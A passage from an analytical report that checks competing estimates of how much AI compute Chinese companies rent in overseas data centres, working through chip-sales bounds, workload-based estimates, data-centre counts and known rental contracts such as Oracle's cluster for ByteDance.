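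IFP wants Washington to tighten the restrictions on Chinese access to foreign cloud services and to make smuggling and legal imports of chips harder. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald was working in 2025, has also called for new restrictions, including stronger checks on who rents the chips and who owns the renting company. A high estimate of remote compute strengthens the case for such measures, so there is reason to check IFP's number against others. ChinaTalk's estimate is about the same, but King's is a third lower.

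The case also depends on how much compute matters to the quality of Chinese models. Despite the 16-fold difference, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months, ServerNews reports. IFP attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger or better one. (China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously.) If distillation explains much of why the gap is so small, cutting off rented chips might widen it by less than the loss of compute suggests. But distillation also requires compute, so the cutoff would still have some effect.

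IFP's three demands make more sense together than separately, because a company that loses its rented chips can try to buy or smuggle others. IFP warned in an earlier paper that with chips like the H200, Chinese developers could build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, though training on them would cost roughly 50% more. So far they have had few H200s. Grunewald estimates 40,000, which would replace only about 4% of the compute that IFP thinks Chinese companies reach abroad.

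## Setting upper and lower bounds from global chip sales

In May 2026, Cassia King of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated upper and lower bounds on how much compute Chinese companies could be renting. Her upper bound is about 9 million H100e, all the compute she thinks cloud companies have available to rent. Her lower bound is 670,000 H100e, the total of reported rentals. She stresses that nobody knows the true figure, but thinks it is probably near the lower bound.

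There is no cap on renting chips, as King points out, but a Chinese company with a licence for Nvidia's H200 can reportedly buy at most 75,000. The lower bound is almost nine times that limit.

### The upper bound: what anyone could rent

King starts with Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. She then subtracts the chips that a Chinese customer could not rent.

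| Step | Subtracted (H100e) | Left (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| All sales, 2022–2025 | – | 20 million |
| Buyers that sell no cloud services, and sales to China | 4 million | 16 million |
| Compute that American frontier labs use at cloud companies | 5 million | 11 million |
| Part of the "Other" buyers | 2 million | 9 million |

After the first subtraction, King lists the remaining owners as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, the neocloud CoreWeave and "Other". Her list omits Amazon, which runs one of the largest clouds. She may have left out only the name, but if she also left out Amazon's chips, the upper bound is too low.

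The second subtraction covers chips used by frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. Nobody else can rent those chips while the labs are renting them. King included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need at least three to six months to test and commission their chips. A data centre that opened that spring could therefore be full of chips from 2025.

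Five million H100e seems about right for this step. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100e. That leaves another 2 to 3 million for Anthropic and the other labs that use cloud companies' chips.

The last 2 million appear to come from "Other", which King examines separately. Some buyers in that category are cloud companies, but others bought chips for their own use.

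The upper bound is the number of chips that anyone could rent, including American banks and European start-ups, so it is not evidence of how much Chinese companies rent. They would need only 7% of it to reach King's lower bound and 11% to reach ChinaTalk's median. If they rented all 9 million H100e, leaving none for any other cloud customer outside the frontier labs, the offshore share would be about 83%, using ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for the compute inside China.

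The true limit on rentals may be lower still. The 9 million may include chips that Google and Microsoft need for their own products, such as search. Smugglers may also have taken some of the chips in "Other" to China, in which case those chips are not for rent. But the calculation stops at the end of 2025, so it excludes chips that cloud companies have bought since. It may also exclude chips owned by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, if Epoch AI assigned those chips to China.

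### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

Chipmakers mostly do not disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. It takes the revenue from earnings reports and the companies' comments on them, and divides it among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price, drawn from analysts, the press and research firms, to get the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100e.

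A wrong estimate of a chip's average price changes the result a good deal, even when the revenue is exactly right. As a made-up example, suppose Nvidia earned $24 billion in a quarter from a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At an average price of $30,000, it would have sold 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At $35,000, it would have sold about 686,000, or 1.7 million H100e.

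Epoch AI can check some of its results against Nvidia's disclosed total sales of Blackwell chips and of the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. It has less information about other companies, and warns that the uncertainty is often significant. The first release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, compared with the 20 million that King used. An error of 10% in the 20 million would be 2 million H100e, three times her lower bound, which does not itself depend on these sales figures.

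A second dataset assigns the chips to owners. Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 to hyperscalers, estimates xAI's and China's shares separately, and groups the buyers it cannot identify as "Other". It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The hyperscalers' share of compute is larger than their share of Nvidia's revenue partly because Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

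"Other" shares the remaining 29%, or about 5.8 million H100e, with CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese owners. Epoch AI calls the category a significant minority of the total and has no full breakdown of it, but a rough calculation is possible:

- Chinese owners had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, which leaves 4.6 million.
- CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. If it gets as much compute from each megawatt as Epoch AI estimates for a large new data centre in Johor, it has about 1 million H100e.
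- xAI probably has less than CoreWeave.

That leaves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e for "Other", or about an eighth to a sixth of the world total. If King subtracted 2 million from this category, she treated more than half of it as unavailable. That may be too much, since Epoch AI thinks the most important owners after the hyperscalers are probably neoclouds, whose business is renting out chips. The rest of "Other" includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments backed by governments outside the United States.

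An error of a million in this category would barely affect the upper bound, which is far above any plausible figure for Chinese rentals. The category matters more because it groups together at least dozens of neoclouds, many of them small, and Chinese customers could be renting from any of them. Even a perfect list of owners would not identify the companies that rent the chips.

### The lower bound: what someone has reported

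For the lower bound, King relied on journalists' investigations, press releases and earnings calls. The reported deals differ mainly in who provides the chips:

- **Hyperscalers.** The best-known case is Oracle's work for ByteDance in Johor. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, considered that relationship the most underappreciated part of Oracle's growth.
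- **Neoclouds and other smaller providers.** Some build a cluster for one large Chinese customer, as Aolani Cloud plans to do for ByteDance in Malaysia. Others sell a large block of capacity, as a Japanese provider did to Tencent.
- **Rentals by start-ups.** These are much smaller, like INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia.

Some reports cannot contribute to the total because they don't give a number of chips. For example, Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, found that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which is good evidence only that such rentals were available.

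Oracle's cluster and INF Tech's were running, but other deals were still partly or wholly planned. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizeable amount of compute in Malaysia. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but it owned only about $100 million of hardware when it was planning a $2.5 billion cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If those chips are as fast as B200s, the planned cluster comes to 90,000 H100e, or 13% of King's lower bound. At the same price per H100e, the hardware Aolani already had comes to about 3,600 H100e. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, which would add about 17,500 H100e.

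Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment. Operators can deliver these contracts in stages, so the number of chips announced may be much larger than the number in use a year later.

The 670,000 H100e is therefore a minimum for the compute that Chinese companies had reportedly arranged to use, but they may have been using less than that in May 2026. The two bounds may also cover different chips, because the upper bound excludes chips sold after 2025 and the lower bound may include clusters whose operators had not yet bought their chips.

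### Is the true figure near the lower bound?

King says her judgement depends on the reports being accurate, but it also depends on their being nearly complete. IAPS, her own institute, describes the number more cautiously in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, as the minimum that China is reportedly accessing.

Later disclosures suggest that the reports were far from complete. At the start of December 2026, Nscale, a British neocloud, was revealed to have about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. Its ties to China were deeper than outsiders had understood, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Tencent's earlier contract in Japan works out at about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, Nscale's deals would cover about 94,000 H100e, or 14% of King's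 lower bound. This is only a rough guide because price depends on contract length, and some of the deals may already have been public when King wrote. Some of the capacity was also still to come, including 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent.

The US government did not have a full list either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to the practice.

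Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a data centre directory entry updated in October 2026, puts this site in Johor at 584,000 H100e and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. If Chinese customers used all of it, the site would account for 87% of King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e. Without it, they would need a great deal of capacity elsewhere to reach that bound.

Comparing rentals with smuggling gives a rough estimate of how much reporters miss. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 2.2 times the total of the documented cases. The same ratio would raise King's figure to about 1.5 million H100e. That ratio is probably too high for rentals, because renting was generally legal and companies sometimes announce their deals. A ratio of 1.5 seems more reasonable and gives about 1 million H100e, close to the ChinaTalk and IFP estimate.

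Counting unbuilt projects, by contrast, overstates the compute in use. If a third of the 670,000 was not yet running in May 2026, the reported compute in use was about 450,000. Multiplying that by 1.5 to account for undisclosed rentals gives 670,000 again. King's judgement was therefore reasonable when she wrote, though partly because the two errors may cancel out. It is less likely to hold for the end of 2026, when operators would have finished more of the planned clusters.

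### From a 60% boost to an offshore share

King writes that rented compute could be boosting China's AI compute by over 60%. A 60% boost would put the offshore share at 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%.

If 670,000 H100e is a 60% boost, King must be assuming that Chinese companies own about 1.1 million. She also calculates that ChinaTalk's figure of one million H100e would be a boost of at least 80%, which implies that Chinese companies own no more than 1.25 million.

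That is much less than the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and smuggled chips probably explain most of the difference. Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of what China obtained legally or made domestically, so those two sources total about 1.2 million. King's implied figure is close to this, which suggests she left out smuggled chips.

The date is also a problem. IAPS applies the 60% boost to 2026, but IFP expected Chinese companies to have 3.6 million H100e at home by the end of that year. The same 670,000 gives very different shares depending on what it is compared with:

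| Compute inside China | H100e | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|
| King's implied figure | 1.1 million | 38% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 27% |
| IFP's forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.6 million | 16% |

The 27% estimate is the best of these for early 2026 because it includes smuggled chips and its figures all date from about the same time. The 16% estimate is probably too low because it combines deals reported by May with chips that Chinese companies would install later in the year.

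King's 38% is only weak confirmation of the 36% from ChinaTalk's medians, because the agreement is mostly a coincidence. She counts about a third less compute abroad than ChinaTalk and about 40% less at home, so the two differences nearly cancel in the percentage.

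## Estimating compute from the work it must do

The estimates so far all start from chips sold, smuggled or rented out. Nick Corvino reached his figure of 2.8 million H100e for ChinaTalk by instead estimating how many chips China's AI systems need for the work they do. He suggests that this method could also help show how much compute Chinese companies rent, because if the work needs more chips than there are in China, the rest may be abroad.

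### The workloads

Corvino separates inference, which runs continuously, from training, which happens in bursts. For inference, he estimates the average number of H100e in use and divides it by 55%, his estimate of how much of their capacity the chips serving users use. They lose the rest to low demand at night, capacity kept spare for traffic peaks, and waiting for data from memory.

Corvino estimates training compute by adding up a year's work in chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. Corvino raises this by half, because he thinks Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute. He uses the result to estimate a year of training at five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked organisations, then adds video models, image models and simulations for self-driving cars. The total is 298 million H100e-hours,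 which appears to include about 50 million for experiments outside the main training runs. He assumes training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours each, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.

| Work | Running on average (H100e) | Utilisation | Chips in service (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using models in their own software | 50,000 | 55% | 91,000 |
| Recommendation systems in apps | 30,000 | 55% | 55,000 |
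| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | 45,000 | 55% | 82,000 |
| Chatbots, video generation, overseas users and other inference | 112,000 | 55% | 204,000 |
| Training runs | 28,000 | 80%, four months a year | 106,000 |
| Experiments | 6,000 | 80%, four months a year | 21,000 |
| Total | 271,000 | | 558,000 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The fourth row is what remains of Corvino's inference total after the first three.)

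He is least confident in the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. There is almost no public information about military use, and it is unclear whether processing footage from China's 600 to 700 million cameras requires powerful chips. The recommendation figure is also hard to estimate, because much of that work runs on specialised chips whose capacity is hard to express in H100e.

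Experiments probably take far more than a sixth of the training budget. The newsletter Interconnected (2026) reports from a tour of Chinese labs that spring that some split their chips 3:1:1 between research, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and post-training (the later refinement). If Corvino's 248 million hours for the main runs are two-fifths of the total, research needs another 372 million hours instead of 50 million. But research goes on all year, so each chip provides three times as many hours for research as for the main runs, and the training pool grows only to about 159,000 H100e.

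### From tokens to chips

The largest single category Corvino describes is enterprise use, where companies send requests to a model from their own software. He measures it in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and starts from American data:

1. OpenAI reported that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Counting each at the minimum gives 290 trillion tokens.
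2. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so 290 trillion tokens take about 362 million H100e-hours.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 41,000 H100e must run continuously.
4. He adds Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and companies' internal systems, largely by judgement. His figures imply an American total of about 125,000 H100e, and he puts China at 40% of that, or 50,000.
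5. At 55% utilisation, 50,000 H100e of work needs 91,000 H100e in service.
6. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips Chinese companies have are in service, which brings the category to 455,000 H100e.

Lowering the last percentage from 20% to 10% doubles the result to 909,000 H100e, and raising it to 40% halves the result to 227,000. The 55% is less uncertain. Corvino's range is 40% to 70%, where 40% would give 125,000 H100e in service at step 5 and 70% would give 71,000.

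The tokens per hour may matter more than utilisation, which Corvino considers the most important input. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that the Chinese government reports 140 trillion tokens a day, a figure that Fortune (2026) attributes to the National Data Administration. At Corvino's rate, processing that many would take 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, 31 times his figure for all inference. An article on the website of the Fujian provincial government (2026) puts daily use at just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end. China's computing capacity grew nowhere near a hundredfold in that year, so most of those tokens must take much less compute to process than Corvino assumed.

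He himself seems to have assumed less compute per token for casual users, estimating that 300 million of them, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. That works out at 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e, 16 times his rate for companies. Small models answering short questions might reach it. At that rate, the official total would need about 470,000 H100e running, twice his inference figure, and his enterprise category would shrink from 50,000 to about 3,000.

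### Is only a fifth of the fleet in service?

The work in Corvino's categories needs 558,000 H100e. He assumes that 20% of the chips are doing this work, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. He thinks the rest are in transit, in clusters that are still starting up, idle between training runs, or in reserve. His range for the share is 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He writes that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over his range, and the change near 20% is about 140,000.

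The 20% comes from conversations and commonly used figures. It has some support from a July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), in which four sources said China's computing centres ran at about 20–30% of capacity. But that report was about centres backed by local governments, which investors and officials often built without considering demand. A company that pays monthly for a cluster in Johor has little reason to leave four-fifths of it idle.

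Corvino may also have allowed for idle time twice. He gets his total of 2.8 million H100e by dividing 558,000 by 20%, which he defines as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. By his own figures, 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.36 million. His total holds up only if the 20% means the share of chips in service, whether busy or not, which would leave more than 2.2 million H100e out of service.

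### Subtracting the chips inside China

Zakaria's three sources inside China add up to about 1.82 million H100e. The residual method treats whatever the work needs beyond that as rented:

rented compute = 2.79 million − 1.82 million ≈ 0.97 million H100e

offshore share = 0.97 / 2.79 ≈ 35%

This is close to Zakaria's own 1.03 million for remote compute because both figures come from subtracting the same 1.82 million from almost equal totals. The match therefore does little to confirm Zakaria's estimate.

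The remainder is also much less certain than either of the figures behind it. If the demand total is 10% too high and the count inside China is 10% too low, the true remainder is about 510,000 H100e, roughly half of what the subtraction gives. Corvino's range for the share of chips in service is much wider than that:

| Chips in service | Total the work implies (H100e) | Remainder (H100e) | Offshore share |
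|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.58 million | 3.76 million | 67% |
| 15% | 3.72 million | 1.90 million | 51% |
| 20% | 2.79 million | 0.97 million | 35% |
| 25% | 2.23 million | 0.42 million | 19% |
| 30% | 1.86 million | 0.04 million | 2% |

This table also keeps the chips inside China at their median, but ChinaTalk's ranges for the three sources allow anything from 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e. With both figures at their extremes, the remainder ranges from minus 1.1 million, which is impossible, to 4.4 million. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, it still ranges from below zero to almost 4 million.

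Subtraction magnifies errors in its inputs, such as the estimate of smuggled chips. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling (660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million) barely changes the share if the four sources are added up, but lowers it from 35% to 27% if the share is found by subtraction. Subtraction starts from a fixed total, so each additional smuggled chip replaces a rented one.

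More basically, the work needs only 558,000 H100e in service, less than a third of what Zakaria counted inside China. There is a remainder only because the method divides that figure by 20%. This assumes a large number of idle chips, some of which the method then places abroad. It doesn't show that there is any work the chips in China could not do.

The subtraction also treats every H100e as interchangeable. ChinaTalk illustrates the mistake with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few large data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak ones, and only 50,000 of the newest, in scattered clusters. Only the first can train the next generation of leading models, because the second country's weaker chips lose too much time moving data from one to another.

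Epoch AI (2026) concludes from Chinese labs' job advertisements that they often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. One could therefore do the subtraction for training alone. At 20% in service, Corvino's training pool comes to 640,000 H100e. Zakaria counts about 670,000 H100e of A100s, A800s, H800s and smuggled chips in China, so the subtraction leaves no training compute abroad. Yet Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models there. Either Corvino's training figure is too low or many of the chips in China are in clusters too small or unreliable for large training runs.

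### How much the match is worth

Corvino and Zakaria presumably worked independently, and their totals differ by only 2%. But Corvino writes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and if he had assumed 25% in service instead of 20%, his total would have been 20% below Zakaria's.

Corvino and Zakaria may also share assumptions, even if neither used the other's results, since they write for the same newsletter and probably read much of the same research. The 20% utilisation figure is a particular concern because estimating a whole country's utilisation requires some idea of how many chips it has. If the people Corvino spoke to had in mind a total like the one Zakaria counted, the agreement is partly circular.

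The match is reasonable evidence that the total is in the low millions, not a few hundred thousand or tens of millions. It barely helps to estimate how much of that is abroad.

### Shortages in 2026

Corvino expected demand to grow quickly, and he says token use worldwide has been growing fivefold each year. If inference grew at that rate in 2026, his method would give about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, far above IFP's forecast of 4.6 million. To do that work with 4.6 million, Chinese companies would need half of their chips in service instead of a fifth. Otherwise they would have to make their models use less compute or turn customers away.

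Some Chinese developers turned customers away. In January, Zhipu cut daily new subscriptions to its coding assistant to 20% of their previous level, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. In February, it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. In July, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions days after releasing Kimi K3. The company wrote "Our GPUs are feeling it" in a statement quoted by Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

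These cases show that demand exceeded one company's capacity at one price in one month, but not by how much or whether the company had planned badly. An analyst at the research firm Omdia thought Moonshot's main problem was probably that it had not foreseen K3's popularity, according to AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026).

Rising prices are broader evidence of a shortage, but only weak evidence of a specifically Chinese one. TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all raised their AI computing prices by April. H100 rents in China had risen by 20–30% since October, according to Chinese media reports cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). But chips were scarce everywhere that spring. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU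 Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

DeepSeek's prices give mixed evidence about whether it is short of compute. It blamed the high price of its V4-Pro model on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", then made a 75% discount permanent a month later, according to Digital Pakistan. In August, DeepSeek (2026) set its off-peak prices at half the peak rate. A company does this when it has spare chips at some hours and too few at others, which fits Corvino's assumption that chips serving users are busy only about half the time.

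Researchers' accounts give more detail on which chips are missing. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports desperate demand for Nvidia chips for training, while researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference. Interconnected reports that most labs still ran on Nvidia chips from before the controls tightened, and that some rented from hyperscalers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also concludes that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. All three writers were on the same tour, however, so their reports are closer to one account than to three.

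In July 2026, China was short of advanced computing capacity while weaker chips were underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling, according to *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026). Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

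So a single utilisation rate for all chips is probably wrong, and using separate rates changes the result of the subtraction. Suppose 20% of the 1.82 million H100e in China is in service, but 60% of the chips rented abroad are, because customers pay for them and need them more. The chips in China then supply about 363,000 of the 558,000 H100e in Corvino's estimate. Supplying the remaining 195,000 takes about 325,000 H100e abroad, a third of what the simple subtraction gives. On these assumptions, 15% of the chips are offshore and they do 35% of the work.

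## Counting data centres, contracts and tenants

Newspapers, banks and research firms have tried to list the foreign data centres that Chinese companies use. Their lists show where the compute is and who rents it, which an estimate of national workloads cannot do. But most of them count buildings or megawatts, and the number of chips is known for only a few contracts. One of those contracts is for a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia, which may account for more than half of the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk and IFP estimate Chinese companies access abroad.

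### About a third of Southeast Asia's data centres

The New York Times found a Chinese connection at at least 29 (34%) of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Its reporters used investment filings, trade records and industry research, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. They counted a data centre if the company that built it was partly Chinese-owned or had Chinese customers.

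This rule can count too many buildings. A builder with a Chinese customer at one site may have another site full of American servers, and it is unclear whether the reporters would have counted both. The rule can also miss buildings, because many operators don't disclose their customers.

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) measured capacity in the same four countries instead of counting buildings. She estimates that 32% of operating capacity is linked to China, based on the owners and tenants she could identify. In Malaysia and Thailand, the linked share is more than 45%. The four-country figure would be 63% if the unknown tenants, who account for about 31% of capacity, were all Chinese.

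The 34% and 32% figures measure how much of Southeast Asia's data-centre industry is connected to China. They don't measure how much of China's compute is in Southeast Asia, so neither is an offshore share, although both are close to the 36% from ChinaTalk's medians. If American cloud companies doubled their capacity in Johor, the China-connected share of the region's industry would fall, but the offshore share would stay the same.

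Of the data centre capacity planned or under construction in Malaysia, JPMorgan tied 3.8 gigawatts to Chinese operators. The law firm Pinsent Masons puts the total at almost 13 gigawatts, which would make the Chinese operators' share about 29%, though JPMorgan may have used a different total. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a Malaysian minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. The Chinese operators' 3.8 gigawatts would be only 16% of that.

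Even the number of buildings is uncertain. The China-Global South Project, citing Malaysian government data, reports 34 existing data centres and 33 upcoming ones in early 2026. If developers had finished all 33 by November, Malaysia would still have had only 67. The minister was probably using a wider definition or including projects where construction had not started.

### The owner is often not the user

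By Garcia Herrero's figures, companies built 16% of the region's data centres for themselves. The other 84% are colocation sites, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. A tenant may be a cloud company that rents its servers to others, so a Chinese developer can be two contracts away from the building's owner.

DayOne, one of the largest operators in Johor, used to be the foreign arm of China's GDS Holdings. As US pressure on Chinese AI grew, GDS gradually reduced its stake, and in January 2025 it made DayOne an independent company, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025). Lee Ting Han, an official who helps coordinate data-centre development in Johor, thought Chinese companies were rebranding to attract a wider range of customers. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues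 reported that in June 2025 ByteDance was still by far DayOne's largest customer by committed power, followed by Oracle. A count of only majority-Chinese operators might therefore have left out DayOne even though its main customer had not changed.

Bridge Data Centres is hard to label for another reason. KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* calls it a Chinese operator, but Faisal writes that the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish it in 2017 and that its backers include California's public pension fund. Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. According to Garcia Herrero, Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, so including or excluding Bridge could substantially change a figure like JPMorgan's.

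Classifying a data centre by its owner can miss a Chinese user when the owner has no obvious connection to China. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026), the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Speedmatrix was among the companies that the United States blacklisted with Megaspeed in November 2026.

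The name on the contract can be just as misleading. In Norway, the British neocloud Nscale rented more than 2,000 B200 chips to Spring (SG), a Singapore company that belongs to ByteDance. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly when it filed for a US share listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

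Banks that finance these buildings face the same uncertainty. Vivian Wong, an analyst at the research firm DC Byte, told KrASIA that banks worry about paying for a site that "might serve Chinese end users" who then cannot get advanced chips. If lenders cannot always tell who will use a building, outside researchers are unlikely to know much more.

Alibaba has opened its sixth data centre in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), which also describes a turn away from foreign AI chips. If Alibaba fills some of its data centres there with chips of its own design, an estimator who looks only for Nvidia clusters would leave those buildings out, even though they add to the compute that Chinese companies reach abroad.

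### Why megawatts do not give chips

Counting megawatts seems more useful than counting buildings, because AI chips use fairly predictable amounts of electricity. In September 2026, Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore, expected to have over 48,000 chips in a little more than 100 megawatts, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). These figures give a conversion rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

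Suppose every megawatt in JPMorgan's figure ran chips like these, each as fast as 2.5 H100s:

3.8 gigawatts / 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 million chips ≈ 4.6 million H100e

IFP expects all Chinese companies together to have that much compute, at home and abroad, at the end of 2026. The minister's 23.5 gigawatts would come to about 28 million H100e if it were all used for AI chips, more than the 20 million that chipmakers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Most of this capacity clearly does not hold AI chips.

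Much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet. Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). In October, it signed letters of intent for up to 500 more, to start operating from the second half of 2027. Together these make up to 580 megawatts, 86% of which is covered only by letters of intent. DayOne's figures also include capacity that isn't operating. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to have more than a gigawatt of committed power within a year, with about half of that operating.

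Operators also have a reason to reserve more electricity than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may sign large supply deals early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The profit could be larger than the penalty for not using the power. This is one anonymous person's account, but it would help explain why the official total is so high.

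Some existing data centres contain ordinary servers. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping. KrASIA reports that TikTok plans to invest $3.8 billion in "data hosting services" in Thailand. Most of that money may go towards storing and delivering videos.

Data centres can also change use, which further complicates the count. YTL set aside 100 of the 500 megawatts at its site in Kulai, Johor, for AI, then turned 80 of them into colocation space, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centre project pipeline unaffected*. The site's AI capacity may still exceed the remaining 20 megawatts, because a colocation tenant can bring in its own Nvidia servers, as Speedmatrix may have done for Alibaba.

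Pinsent Masons notes that Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Malaysia, as have Tencent and Alibaba. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, also describes American and Chinese technology giants putting billions of dollars into Malaysian data centres.

Even if a data centre holds only AI chips and has one Chinese tenant, its power capacity is consistent with a wide range of compute. At the power ratings of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, 650 megawatts would run about 520,000 H100s or 371,000 B200s, which equal 929,000 H100e. Both totals are too high because cooling and networking also need power, but the B200s would still provide almost 80% more compute.

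### Contracts with a known number of chips

A contract that gives the number and type of chips avoids most of these problems. The table converts the best-documented contracts to H100e, counting each B200 or B300 as 2.5. The B300 is about as fast as the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Customer and provider | Place | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, from Oracle | Southeast Asia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | Running, but the size is a projection for summer 2026 |
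| ByteDance, from Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | At most partly running in September 2026 |
| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Contract reported, number in use unclear |
| Tencent, from Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Planned |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,750 | Running |
| ByteDance, from Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 5,000 | In use, according to a company filing |
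| Alibaba, from Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Reported in use |

The known contracts add up to about 780,000 H100e. The evidence is best for some of the smallest contracts. Nscale's filing is a company's own disclosure to investors, but it covers less than 1% of the total. The Oracle cluster makes up 80%, and its size is a forecast.

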